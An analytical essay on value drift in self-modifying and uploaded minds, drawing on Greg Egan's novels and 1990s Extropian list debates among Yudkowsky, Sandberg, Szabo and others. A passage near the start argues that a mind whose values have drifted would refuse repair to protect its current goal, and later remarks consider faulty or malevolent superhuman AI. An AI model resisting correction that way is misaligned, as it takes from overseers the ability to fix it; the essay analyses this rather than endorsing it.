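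An edit for one purpose can change something else. A surgeon might reduce her sensitivity to distress to keep her hands steady, and then stop noticing when her husband is unhappy. She judged the edit by her present values but was wrong about its effects. According to *Preference stability*, a less advanced agent may not understand which changes lead to which outcomes, so it may have no safe way to improve itself even if it wants to. The reassuring result about mistaken beliefs doesn't cover this case, because agents in that model always get exactly the new policy they select. Everitt and colleagues describe an extreme precaution, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its code only after proving that the change will serve its goals. Nobody knows how to prove such a thing about a brain. The surgeon could try the edit on a copy of herself first, but she would probably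 check whether the copy's hands were steady and not whether it still noticed her husband's unhappiness.

A goal can also keep its wording while its meaning changes, as it does for the people with the loyalty implant in *Quarantine*. Suppose a man makes himself permanently determined to protect human beings. Centuries later he concludes that software minds are the real human beings and that people with bodies were only an early stage, so he protects the software minds at the others' expense. He is as devoted as ever and has made no further edits to his mind. Omohundro expected self-improving minds to clarify their goals so that later versions would serve them properly. But to clarify a vague goal, a mind has to decide what the goal meant, and it can use only its current beliefs and feelings to decide. The new reading may be an improvement, as when people who believed in the rights of man came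 to include women.

Some edits remove the wish to reverse them, and Inoshiro's loss of the will to strive does so almost by definition. The goal-preservation argument explains why this problem is so general. If the arsonist succeeds, the agent that now wants to burn books has the same reason to refuse a repair as the book lover had to refuse the edit, which is to protect its current goal. The lower rows of the table are therefore probably too optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that a mind that has strayed can turn back as easily as it can go on. A mind that keeps editing itself may sooner or later reach values that make it refuse any further change, and stay there.

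When a mind grows or merges with others, there may be nobody left to object on behalf of its old values. If a hundred people merged into one mind that gave everyone's values equal weight, no values would be lost, but each person's would have only a hundredth of the influence on the mind's decisions. The absorbed people in *Blood Music* have a far smaller share than that among the noocytes. A single mind could dilute its own values in the same way, by keeping every old concern and acquiring many new ones. Each of the hundred people could have refused to merge, but some might have had good reasons to agree, such as safety from an enemy. After the merger, the mind has the values of the whole group and no particular reason to restore one member's share.

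### Is drift a loss if every self approves?

The surgeon made a mistake by her own standards. But if a mind went through 229 edits without regretting any of them, it would be harder to say that something had gone wrong. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a good reason to think that nothing had. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he pointed out that people have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to be moved by something other than his craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts against the desire he has made his own.

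By this standard, self-editing could make people freer. The unwilling addict could delete his craving and become more like the person he wants to be. Max More hoped to rise above his animal urges for similar reasons. If every self in a long series chose its desires and is still glad to have them, each has the kind of will that Frankfurt thought worth having, which few living people have. The original self might be appalled by the last one, but teenagers would often be appalled by the adults they become, and those adults don't usually think they should have stayed the same.

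But edits can change second-order desires too. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it weakened. A man with a loyalty implant who is glad to be loyal is in a similar position. Frankfurt later argued that a person is responsible for what he does if he identifies with the desires behind it, however he came to identify with them. That is hard to accept when somebody else has installed the approval, but easier when the earlier self chose the edit freely and had a fair idea of what it would do, as every self in the series of 229 might have. Still, each of them judged only a change of 1 per cent, and nobody approved the change as a whole.

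Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a way to describe what the original self might lose. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological and comes in degrees. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having an earlier desire. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, where "strong" means at least half as many direct links as ordinary people have from one day to the next. If the selves in the numerical example differ only in their values, each is strongly connected to the next, so the last is continuous with the first even though they share only a tenth of their values.

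Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity. On his view, the original self has less reason to regard the last self's life as her own survival, even though she became that self smoothly and by choice. Her loss is a matter of degree, and it is smaller if she keeps her memories. Ordinary people also lose connections over a lifetime, and Parfit found his view of survival liberating.

In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks, because he thinks the man who asks will no longer be him. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought she could reasonably believe that she had made her promise to the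 young man, and that the older man could not release her from it. The document works as a Schelling fence, which his wife enforces by refusing consent.

The older man may have discovered that the peasants would immediately lose the land to moneylenders, or he may simply have come to enjoy being rich. If he has learned something important, the young man might have agreed with him had he known it too, and the fence now prevents an improvement. If comfort has changed him, the older man's sincere approval of his new values is exactly what the young man feared. A self-editing mind could draw the same distinction by asking whether its original self would accept the whole change if told everything the mind has learned since. It could even wake a stored copy and ask, though the copy might start to change as it listened.

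Frankfurt's account and Parfit's account of survival are mostly about the person who changes, but other people may have relied on the old values. If an uploaded mother drifts until she no longer cares about her descendants, they lose someone who cared whether they lived, even if she approved of every edit.

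## What did transhumanist readers take from these stories in the 1990s?

Many Extropians hoped to become uploads, so these stories described something that might happen to them. They discussed the books on their email list, usually in passing while recommending novels or arguing about technology. Some admired Egan's strange minds, and others used his plots to think through a problem. When they worried about what an upload would want, they argued more often from biology, economics or engineering than from fiction.

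### The reading list of October 1997

On 11 October 1997 Max More asked the list to help him update the four-year-old recommended reading for his Principles. He wanted one or two books on each subject that expressed Extropian ideas. His draft began with ten books for readers who wanted a quick introduction. Two were fiction, Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and Marc Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*. Egan, Vinge and Sterling appeared only in the fiction section at the end.

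Some members suggested other books by Egan. More replied the next evening that Egan was one of his favourite science fiction writers and that he would definitely include the "brilliant" *Axiomatic*. He was "not so keen on" *Permutation City*, and didn't explain why, but said he might include it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied by pasting in the scene where Peer tears out his own heart. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fallen in love with Egan's description of uploading because it was truly "ALIEN" and had no "gosh-wow". He called the novel required reading, a rating he did not give to Vinge's *True Names* or *Marooned in Realtime*.

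Yudkowsky meant "alien" as praise. The critic Farnell later thought Peer had thrown away his humanity, but Yudkowsky thought the character showed that Egan had imagined an upload properly. He was praising a description, though, and didn't say he wanted to live like Peer. He also chose a scene in which Peer still has Kate to argue with and still refuses some edits. His post doesn't mention the table legs, which horrified him when he wrote about them years later.

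He valued *Quarantine* instead as a technical study of why nobody can control humans or "Powers" by setting arbitrary goals to high levels. "Powers" was Vinge's word for superhuman minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The loyalty mod in *Quarantine* imposes such a goal on Nick Stavrianos and his colleagues, who stay devoted to the Ensemble but still turn against their employers.

Yudkowsky himself extended the idea to Powers. Nick welcomes a loophole because he still has most of his old personality and dislikes taking orders. A mind built from scratch around a single goal might have no older wants that conflict with it, although its makers could still have defined the goal badly. Yudkowsky also added an aphorism comparing people who hope to use Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics to control AIs to people who hope to talk to them through the Lens of Arisia, a telepathic device from E. E. Smith's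 space operas. Nothing in the aphorism obviously comes from *Quarantine*, so he may have already held this view and admired Egan for working it out in detail.

Anders Sandberg replied the following morning that *Permutation City* wasn't a good novel to read, but he called it "*the* book about uploading". For Extropian ideas he preferred Egan's *Distress* and, "of course", the collection *Axiomatic*, which he proposed for the canon. More and Sandberg therefore agreed on *Axiomatic*, whose title story is about a man who suspends his belief that killing is wrong and then goes back to make the change permanent. Neither mentioned that story, and they may have had in mind the collection's several stories about copied and replaced brains.

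Hal Finney, another regular contributor, thought *Permutation City* had two flaws. He found it implausible that a more detailed simulation could overcome or destroy a less detailed one, as happens when the insect-like creatures explain their world and the city begins to fail. He also disliked Durham's history, in which one man remembers being uploaded and another, in a different universe, has the same brain state because he is insane. Finney granted that such a coincidence must happen somewhere if there are infinitely many universes, but he wrote that, by the same reasoning, an insane alien somewhere has imagined all of human history and believes it is Hal Finney.

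These are objections to the book's metaphysics. A reader could agree or disagree with them whether or not they believed that uploads would become like Peer. Finney took no position on whether uploads would, so his dislike of the novel is no evidence that its account of changed motives bothered him.

### Would the copy be me?

In several other threads, readers cited Egan when discussing whether an upload would be the same person as the original. On 31 October 1996 the Australian writer Damien Broderick replied to a member who thought that uploading only starts a second consciousness that believes it is you. Broderick recommended *Permutation City*, *Axiomatic* and the forthcoming *Diaspora* for their variations on the problem. He himself thought that a copy of a living person is somebody else. He said he would "mutter a very rude word and go home" if offered a perfect copy of himself, or a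 hundred of them, in exchange for accepting a lethal injection.

Broderick would refuse to be uploaded even if no copy's values ever drifted from his, because he believes he would be dead. Someone who agrees with him doesn't need the examples of Peer or Inoshiro to reject uploading, at least if the procedure destroys the brain.

A similar discussion in November 1997 concerned Egan's "Learning to Be Me", in which people carry a small computer, the jewel, that learns to imitate the brain and eventually replaces it. Sandberg said the story raises the question of whether you would dare to switch over to the emulation, and he warned that its conclusion was worrying. He was at least unsettled by the possibility that the wrong person survives, even though the jewel is supposed to want exactly what its owner wants.

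A member could evidently follow the debate about uploading for some time without hearing of the jewel, Egan's best-known device. Broderick was surprised that Damien Sullivan, another member, had only just come across the story, because he supposed the jewel was by now a standard idea among people interested in uploading. Sullivan replied that he hadn't read much fiction about uploading. He knew the subject from the Extropian websites and mailing lists, and if anyone there had proposed putting a small neural network in your head to practise being you for twenty years, he had missed it.

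By 21 February 2000, Broderick was treating Egan's work as the standard for others to meet. When someone asked what it is like to be uploaded, he named *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* with an emphatic, repeated "of course". He was recommending the novels as worked examples when he said that new models would have to "tussle" with Egan's. A person could engage with Egan's models and still conclude that uploading would be delightful, if they could answer the problems he raises.

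### *Diaspora* and *Blood Music* as good news

Sandberg sent his review of *Diaspora* to the list on 17 October 1997. It begins with a one-word "micro review": "WOW!!!" He praised the ten-dimensional physics, the neutron stars and the description of how the conceptory makes new citizens. He looked up his notes from an old topology course to follow one part of the argument.

He also noticed how little the characters had drifted. They rewrite parts of their minds, merge and make mutated copies of themselves, yet he found them "pretty human in many ways". He thought Egan could not have made them too alien, because readers of a novel have to be able to identify with somebody. If he was right, Yatima's steadiness tells us very little about real posthumans, since any publishable novel about them has to include recognisable motives. Peer's strangeness is also weak evidence that posthumans would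 drift, since Egan chose that too, and Yudkowsky's reaction shows that some readers enjoyed it.

Sandberg doesn't mention Inoshiro's loss of the will to strive. He may have wanted to avoid spoiling the plot, or found the loss less interesting than the physics. But on his web guide, the *Transhuman Page*, he recommended Egan for stories on themes including ethics, identity and the modification of the mind, so he had noticed that Egan's characters change themselves.

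Sandberg was just as cheerful about Bear's *Blood Music*. On 27 February 1998 he included it in a list of specifically posthuman fiction, with *Permutation City*, *Diaspora* and *Schismatrix*, and didn't comment on what happens to the people who are absorbed. On 12 August he recommended it to another member as worth reading from a transhumanist point of view. He called it "probably one of the few real Singularity stories around", and added that Bear was good for readers who like very big things blowing up. In the same message he described Olaf Stapledon's novels from the 1930s as "pessimistic but grand", but he gave no such warning about Bear's book.

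Some members of the list disliked the idea of merging into a larger mind. In September 1996 one member predicted that living matter would go on consuming everything around it until the Earth was one huge blob. Ray Peck replied that he didn't want to live in a "teeming, feasting soup". Crosby (1996), in *Panplasmodaemonium*, thought the picture sounded like grey goo and described Paul Di Filippo's story "Distributed Mind", in which an intelligent and benevolent goo takes over the Earth. Peck had objected before Crosby mentioned the story, so the prediction was enough to put him off.

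Readers also didn't always think of *Blood Music* when it would have been useful. In March 1999, in a thread about Yudkowsky's plans for an AI, Ross Finlayson chose a different Bear novel, *Eon*, as his example of beings that assimilate others. Its aliens record everything they meet, and it reminded him of the Borg from *Star Trek*. He said he had read hundreds of science fiction books, but none in the last several years.

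### What would show that a story changed someone's mind

Admiration is easy to find in these posts, but it is poor evidence of influence because people often admire books that match their existing views. The best evidence would be a reader's account that names a story, says what the reader believed before, and explains that the story made them trust uploads or amplified people less. An account written soon after reading would be more reliable, because the reader would have had less time to forget any other reasons for the change.

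A reader might also use a story to argue against a particular plan, for example by telling a friend that the edit she was considering would turn her into Peer. That would show that the story gave him a way to express his doubt, but he might have had the doubt anyway. A post that merely resembles the plot of an earlier book is even weaker evidence of influence, because two people who think about editable minds can easily reach the same idea separately.

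In a discussion of identity in August 1997, Anton Sherwood imagined that he wanted to be more like Alice, and that one of Alice's deep traits was a wish to be more like Bob, who in turn might want to be like someone else. If Sherwood edits himself to resemble Alice, he acquires her wish and then wants to become more like Bob. Each edit follows from his values at the time, but he doesn't know where the chain will end. He also suggested that a biographical encyclopedia of the far future might replace birth and death dates with the period during which someone's personality stayed sufficiently similar to what it had been at a known date. This is close to the 90 per cent rule for a self-editing mind.

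Sherwood introduced the idea by saying that there was "room for a short story" about it, so he evidently thought fiction had not yet used it, or at least had not used it up. This suggests that he didn't get it from Egan's *Permutation City*, which had come out three years earlier.

### Doubts and hopes that came from elsewhere

Other members also expected their wants to change, and some looked forward to it. In *what to change?*, from July 1997, Perry described how he might turn himself into a giant computer built from microscopic machines. He admitted that five seconds into thinking a trillion times faster, he would almost certainly discover something more interesting to be. At that speed, five seconds is nearly 160,000 years of thought. He saw this as a limit on what he could predict, and gave no sign that it made him reconsider.

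Eugene Leitl was impatient with people who expected uploads to keep their old tastes. On 16 July 1998, when the list was discussing uploads who might have little hope of getting a regular body, he asked why they should want one. He saw no reason to limit himself to human senses if he could use particle detectors and arrays of telescopes. On this view, Hawthorne's tears over real sunlight in *Permutation City* would show a lack of imagination.

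People worried more about competition than about self-editing. In July 1996 Lyle Burkhead, quoted by another member, expected people to take charge of their own evolution and direct it towards different goals. He doubted that this variety would last, because the Darwinian competition would turn vicious and people with frivolous goals might not survive it. The other man, who also expected large changes in what people want, replied that people's values would multiply once they had spread out into space.

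The roboticist Hans Moravec had already given a reason to expect that competition would be hard on uploads in particular. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he estimated that a human mind would take up less than 10¹⁵ bits, and that its simulated body and immediate surroundings might take a thousand times more. An artificial mind could use less storage because it doesn't need the "life support" that keeps a body-oriented human mind sane. By these figures, almost all of an upload's storage would go to simulating its body and surroundings. An upload that learned to do without them could fit about a thousand copies of itself in the same space.

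Nick Szabo, who wrote for the same circle, developed this into a theory of what uploads would have to want. An upload might include the neurons but leave out the hormones, glands and gut, and Szabo didn't know whether that would preserve 90 per cent of someone's identity or 10 per cent. People spend much of their time eating, sleeping and looking for sex because their hormones drive them to it. He called the problem "phantom motivation", by analogy with the phantom limbs that amputees feel.

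Szabo thought the worst result would be an upload with no motivation at all. It might see no reason to expand its memory, explore the universe or even go on existing, and it could just as well hide in an archive until the universe ended. He pointed out that somebody has to strongly want these things, not just agree in the abstract that they are worth doing.

Szabo thought the obvious remedy, simulating the glands as well, could be ruinous. Uploads would have to compete with trading programs, artificial life and more experienced uploads. One that used its computing time on simulated landscapes and old sexual fantasies might go bankrupt and be filed away in a museum or merged into someone else. So even an upload that could keep its human drives perfectly might have to give them up.

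Szabo recommended that people start changing before they upload. They could try to attach sexual desire to learning or to a growing bank balance, which he called "fetish engineering", and train themselves to enjoy good software the way they now enjoy music. Later, they could hunger for memory and computing power instead of fat and protein. He proposed measuring progress by the number of hours a day that someone still spends on "obsolete biological ends". He insisted that none of this had to be cold, and that the new tastes should exceed the old ones in elegance and in "raw powerful lust".

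Szabo feared that an upload would lose its motives, so he recommended replacing them, going further than most of Egan's characters do. Peer's exoself gives him passions at random, and they need not be useful to anyone. Szabo would choose passions that help their owner survive and grow. This gives him a standard for judging an edit, but it also lets the market largely decide what people will want. Someone who follows his advice might end up solvent, immortal and passionate about trading computer memory, with no interest in the people he had hoped to live for. Szabo thought political correctness, social norms and current personal taste had no bearing on who would succeed. He may be right, but anyone considering his advice must still use their current tastes to decide whether that kind of success is worth having.

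The argument rests on claims about glands and prices and doesn't depend on any novel about uploads. It also differs from the plots of these stories. In *Permutation City*, the Copies have approximate bodies that can taste toast, and those who despair do so because of where they find themselves, not because they lack hormones.

Other members worried that uploads and amplified people would keep their human motives. One contributor to a February 1998 thread thought that whoever became "hyper-enhanced" first would win, and that everyone else might die. The winner would see every human being as a potential rival and would probably find killing them the most efficient solution. This is a blunter version of Vinge's fear of fang and talon. The contributor expected rich criminals and governments to behave as they always have, and wanted an organisation of better people to become enhanced before them.

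### Yudkowsky and den Otter, August 1999

The longest of these arguments was between Yudkowsky and a member called den Otter. Den Otter wanted people to upload and improve themselves before anyone built a superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI first. On 1 August 1999 Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line. They wrote about "IA", for intelligence amplification, and "Powers", and Yudkowsky mentioned a "Perversion", the name in *A Fire Upon the Deep* for a Power that turns malevolent. They took a good deal of vocabulary from Vinge, but neither based an argument on one of his plots.

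Yudkowsky mainly objected that uploading would come too late. He expected that around 2015, if progress continued at its current rate, self-copying microscopic machines would give a single person in a laboratory the power to destroy the world. He thought AI was possible by about 2020. Based on a study by Ralph Merkle, he estimated that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would not upload one person until 2040. Den Otter wanted a procedure that left the brain unharmed and was available to many people at once, which Yudkowsky thought would not be possible until 2060.

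In 1999, den Otter proposed a plan to make uploading safe. Researchers would start with animals, then move on to volunteers who didn't fully understand what uploading could do for them, such as keen players of computer games, who he imagined would line up for the ultimate game, "ExistenZ style", after David Cronenberg's film of the same year. Once uploaded, a person could run slow copies of himself, test different settings on them, and then delete or merge with them. If a change worked, he would adopt it and start again.

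Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed. The partial minds that Hawthorne's program discards in *Permutation City* would have illustrated his question very well. He had called the novel required reading less than two years earlier, but he doesn't mention it in his reply to den Otter.

Yudkowsky and den Otter both expected ordinary human motives to disappear. Yudkowsky had already told den Otter that "we'll lose bonding, honor, love, all the romantic stuff". He said altruism would remain, by which he meant acting on what is true and right. Den Otter was also willing to give up parts of himself, but he insisted that the resulting mind must start out as him, because he wanted to feel "the glory of ascension" himself.

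Yudkowsky found this unreasonable. If two programs converge on exactly the same state, he asked, does it matter whether the one that started the process was den Otter or Bill Gates? His question is central to the inheritance argument, because if minds lose the traces of their origin as they grow, starting as a human makes no difference to the result. Yudkowsky was assuming that minds converge. Den Otter could have denied this, but instead he answered that his own consciousness had to continue, and that Gates's survival would be of little use to him once he himself was dead.

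They also disagreed about selfishness. Den Otter argued that a mind must survive to do anything else, so a minimum of selfishness is rational for any mind. Yudkowsky replied that survival helps with most goals but not all. Someone who wants to maximise human pleasure, for example, might sensibly die in a raid on the headquarters of people trying to prevent it. He thought den Otter had noticed that survival is useful for many purposes and then treated it as a purpose in itself.

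For similar reasons, Yudkowsky said he would rather trust an AI than an upload, or even himself. He made an engineering argument that evolution had never designed the human mind to be upgraded, so an AI made to serve his goals would be cheaper and more reliable than a "hacked-up" version of himself. This is as strong a doubt about enhanced humans as any in the period. He was not confident that AI would be safe either. He put the chance that superhuman minds would be benevolent at 50 per cent, and said it felt like 10 on some days and 70 on others.

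When den Otter told him that his motives were "very human indeed", Yudkowsky agreed that they had started that way but said they had changed. He had once believed that the Singularity was absolutely good and that the minds it produced would be nice to people. Now he was unsure what absolute good was, and he no longer cared about his own survival or humanity's except as a means to it. He said that a "fully logical justification system" had replaced his original motives. Anyone who doubted him could follow the change in his old posts.

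Testing for influence requires statements like this one, in which Yudkowsky gives his earlier view, his later view and what changed his mind. He attributes the change to a system of reasoning, but he could be wrong about the cause, and he may have forgotten a book that set him thinking. He also told den Otter that fixed initial goals are "unnecessary and unstable", which is close to what he had admired in *Quarantine*. But he referred den Otter to his own document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and didn't mention Egan.

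His account also describes value drift without any technology. He reasoned his way out of caring about his own survival and approved of the result. Den Otter, who still cared about his, thought that if logic told him to kill himself, it could "kiss my ass". An amplified person who argued herself out of her human attachments might also approve of the change while her friends objected.

### Did the stories make anyone more doubtful?

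Yudkowsky came much closer to crediting a story when he said, according to a reviewer, that *Diaspora* had "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". He also called *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, a forum post about Egan's later novel *Zendegi*, reproduces part of the review.

According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky said that *Diaspora* changed his thinking, apparently by a lot, but the review doesn't give the date of the remark or the direction of the change. The novel might have made him doubt that minds keep their human motives, given him a more attractive idea of life as software, or simply impressed him with how quickly such minds could think. His August 1999 explanation doesn't mention the novel, which had been out for two years. The remark and the explanation could both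 be true, since a book can start a train of thought that its reader later remembers as pure logic.

There is fairly good evidence that Egan influenced at least one prominent transhumanist, but no clear case from the 1990s of a reader coming to distrust uploads because of a story. The doubts that people explained at any length came from other sources, and several were stronger than anything the same people wrote about the novels. Members of the list did sometimes credit a book with changing minds. During the reading-list exchange, Sandberg urged More to include J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, a scientist's work of speculation, because it had influenced transhumanist thinking "very much". He made no such claim for *Permutation City*, although he considered it the book about uploading.

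The absence of a clear case is only weak evidence that none existed. The list carried about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, and a handful of threads can't represent them all. The earliest of these posts dates from 1996, two years after *Permutation City* appeared and eleven after the novel *Blood Music*, by which time a reader's first shock would have worn off. Many of the posts are short notes that recommend a dozen books at once to a stranger, and a reader who was disturbed by Inoshiro's story had little reason to say so there.

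Members could discuss the motives of Egan's characters when something prompted them to. In December 2001, Finney and Sandberg discussed the scene in which Inoshiro burns the old soft-drink can. Finney, whom Sandberg quoted in his reply, thought it absurd to suppose any society could keep itself free of ideas that spread like parasites. He thought Yatima and Inoshiro were as much slaves to their own ideas as people are to their soft drinks.

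## How were the stories used after 2000, and can fiction count as evidence?

Most members mentioned these books only in passing on the Extropians' list. After 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long reply to one scene in *Permutation City*, and Greg Egan explained in interviews what he had been trying to do. Yudkowsky also argued that nobody should treat a novel as evidence about the future, which puts the value of all these stories in doubt.

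### *Accelerando* and the traffic in ideas

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), three generations of one family live through the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Software minds take apart the inner planets to build computers, and trade with each other in an economy that ordinary people can't follow. Anyone who wants to compete in it must alter their mind until little of it is still human. The remaining humans retreat to the outer solar system.

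Competition causes the harm in the novel, as it did in the arguments of Hans Moravec and Nick Szabo, who expected uploads that spent their computing time on human pleasures to lose out in the market. Max More has claimed that the novel's ideas came from the Extropians' list. The resemblance makes this plausible, but More led the group and had a reason to claim credit, and a novelist who thought about the economics of uploads could have reached similar conclusions alone.

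If More is right, Stross borrowed the future in *Accelerando* from Szabo's friends among the Extropians, so the novel isn't independent support for what they predicted. A reader who found the same future in Szabo's essay and Stross's novel might think the two writers had worked it out separately.

### Yudkowsky's answer to the table legs

Yudkowsky admired Peer, the self-editing Copy, in 1997, but in December 2008 he wrote in *Complex Novelty* that if making table legs, as Peer does, were all the future had to offer, he didn't know whether he could bring himself to try for it. He presented a series of essays on "Fun Theory", his account of what would keep a very long life worth living, as his reply to Egan.

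His argument begins with the claim that learning uses up fun, and that a cleverer mind uses it up faster. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. Solving a second scrambled cube teaches them less, and a four-dimensional version may not teach them anything as basic. One solution for Peer would be to make him so unintelligent that every table leg was a new challenge.

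Yudkowsky thought growth was a better cure. A larger mind can enjoy new problems as the old ones become too easy, just as a human can enjoy a Rubik's Cube and a chimpanzee can't. The number of problems that a mind of size N can represent grows roughly as 2ᴺ. Only a small share are hard enough to be interesting but still solvable, and many of those teach the same lesson. But he thought that even if the number worth doing grew only as N², so that a mind twice the size had four times as many, there would still be far more than anyone could bear to finish before moving up a level.

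Egan disagrees about what a mind can gain by growing. Yudkowsky noticed that Egan seemed to think humans could understand anything understandable, and Egan said much the same in an interview with Russell Blackford (2009). He compared minds to computers, saying that his 1988 Amiga could carry out any calculation his 2008 iMac could, if he was willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that humans had already crossed a similar threshold in reasoning, so greater minds would be faster and better informed but wouldn't understand in a different way. On this view, Peer can't escape boredom by becoming a higher sort of mind, though he could still have endless things to learn.

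Yudkowsky's argument about cubes and chimpanzees doesn't depend on Egan's novel, though Peer gave him a vivid example of what he feared. The argument also partly fails to address Peer's situation, because Peer hasn't run out of harder pursuits. If a mind has stopped caring about discovery, proving that plenty is left to discover gives it no reason to look.

Yudkowsky's other complaint does apply to Peer. He wrote that a mind which edits itself to love carving table legs might as well edit itself to love noughts and crosses, and that neither is a worthy use of human intelligence. Peer doesn't share this value judgement, and neither did some of the people who commented on the essay. One reader defended the pleasure of making things without having to justify their educational value. Another couldn't see why solving one more arbitrary mathematical problem was better than turning one more table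 leg.

### Altering a brain piece by piece

In January 2009, Yudkowsky came closer to the subject of Egan's fiction when he argued that people who upgraded their own brains would be racing against madness. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they now are. Enlarging one region forces all the others to work under conditions they didn't evolve for.

His main example was Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with it are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Yudkowsky suggested that their frontal cortex is roughly normal while regions at the back of the brain are smaller, so signals from the frontal cortex override others more often. If he is right, a change in the balance between healthy parts can alter how a person feels about other people without anyone changing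 those feelings directly.

The first upgrades might succeed, but each would take the brain further from the conditions it can tolerate. Yudkowsky warned that people might not notice if their goals shifted only slightly each time. Testing an upgrade on a copy of oneself might not help either, because some forms of madness could take a long time to appear. He described an alternative, which was to build a well-designed AI first and let it guide the changes. He thought this would take extremely precise knowledge, and that a faulty AI would probably kill everyone. People who upgraded themselves might succeed by trial and error, or they might become insane gods who ruled over everyone else. In 1999 he had wanted the AI first, but here he called the choice a gigantic dilemma and didn't try to settle it.

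Commenters found some weak points. One said that people's goals already change over a lifetime and that people are mostly pleased with the result. Another pointed out that evolution had to economise on food, which is now cheap, so some improvements might be easy. A third thought that speeding up every part of a brain by the same amount would preserve the balance between the parts. That would help an upload that only wanted to think faster, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity, but not one that wanted to think better.

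Although Yudkowsky was describing value drift through self-modification, he based this case on neurology and evolution and did not draw on Egan or any other novelist. One commenter suggested that the predicament would make an interesting science fiction story.

### Did Egan mean his characters as warnings?

When Farr (1997), in *Piffle interview*, asked what readers could expect from *Diaspora*, Egan described a long journey in search of understanding and safety after an astrophysical disaster. He didn't mention anyone losing their old values. A few months later he told Marisa O'Keeffe, in *noise! interview* (1998), that he had wanted to show the world of software minds through an insider who finds it normal. He said *Permutation City* was about people for whom the change was new and traumatic, and he now wanted to have some fun with the possibilities. He realised that readers might find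 contented software even more disturbing than miserable software.

Egan was also suspicious of warnings in general. He told O'Keeffe that a lot of science fiction is biased towards disaster, and that he would hate to see a government ban animal organ transplants because of a bestseller about pig viruses. He described his own work as "musing out loud" while he tried to think something through. O'Keeffe reminded him that he had earlier spoken of mapping both the dangers and the benefits of deep personality changes. Egan didn't object to that description, which fits the books better than "warning" does.

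In one partial exception, Egan told Carlos Pavón in *The Way Things Are* (1998) that *Diaspora* shows dangerous extremes in two directions, and that people who ignore the external world for a life of pure thought face certain perils. The citizens of Konishi, who nearly forget that fleshers can die, come close to one of these extremes. But Egan also said in the same answer that abstraction can be the key to understanding the physical world.

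Egan meant some of the change as a forecast. He told Pavón that nobody could seriously expect people in virtual reality to spend centuries imitating us when they could reshape themselves as they liked. He said many things central to our lives would vanish or look very different. He told Blackford that the ways software people could manipulate themselves seemed to him "logically unavoidable", and he separated this from the metaphysics of *Permutation City*, which he didn't want to repeat in everything he wrote.

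This is in some tension with something else Egan said in 2009. When David Conyers asked him about transhuman characters in *Virtual Worlds and Imagined Futures*, Egan replied that he hated the word "transhuman" because it suggests something alien and incomprehensible. He preferred to stress the continuity between people of different eras, who want much the same things: less violence and disease, more knowledge, a chance to express themselves, and better lives for their descendants. This view is close to the inheritance argument.

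Perhaps Egan thought that people's broad aims would last while their habits, bodies and pleasures changed. Yatima, who is curious and loyal to friends, is a good example. Peer, whom Egan didn't mention, is a poor one, because he has no descendants to provide for and no audience for his operas, and he may lose interest in learning when his exoself next changes his interests.

Egan disagreed with transhumanists mainly about how soon and how easily any of this could happen. He told Blackford that he didn't feel they had misunderstood his books, but he thought many of them assumed that any desirable idea was practical, perhaps even imminent, if it didn't obviously break the laws of physics. One had written to tell him that every intelligent person should be working on uploading, and that those who failed to hasten it would have blood on their hands. Egan was in favour of immortality, but he thought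 that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the upheaval could easily cause more bloodshed than an ordinary century. He was even more scornful of plans to hand the planet to a benign superhuman AI. He criticised transhumanists' judgement, but he didn't tell them that they would become like Peer.

Egan later put such people into his fiction. In *Zendegi*, a man called Nate Caplan introduces himself to a researcher and asks her to upload him. The reviewer quoted in *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* found the satire mild and rather feeble, and thought Egan was too nice to be nasty. The online essay *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"* describes a more recent story in which a Colorado sheriff investigates the destruction of a vault of frozen heads while her deputy dotes on a police chatbot. In the discussion that followed, a reader who loved Egan's early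 work said they had once read all of "Orphanogenesis", the opening of *Diaspora*, to ChatGPT to help it understand itself. Another participant replied that this was exactly the sort of thing Egan was reacting to.

### Why a good plot is poor evidence

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) gave a general reason to distrust one's sense of which futures are realistic. He supposed that people judge a scenario partly by how familiar it feels, and that much of what they hear about the future comes from films and novels. They would then overestimate the chance of whatever makes a good story, a tendency he called *good-story bias*. Few people have seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch, but that outcome may be more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat robots. Bostrom recommended giving more credence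 to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

He offered this as a hypothesis and didn't measure the bias. But Egan's remarks show how such a bias could get into careful fiction. He told Conyers that he spent a few years wondering how to write about a man who can choose what makes him happy, before he saw that it would be far more vivid if the man had first lost the ability to be happy at all. Egan chose the brain tumour in "Reasons to Be Cheerful" for this effect on readers, so it isn't evidence of how people would usually come to edit their pleasures. He also told Blackford that future minds might be so different that we would struggle to relate to them, but that there was "not much point writing a novel based on that premise".

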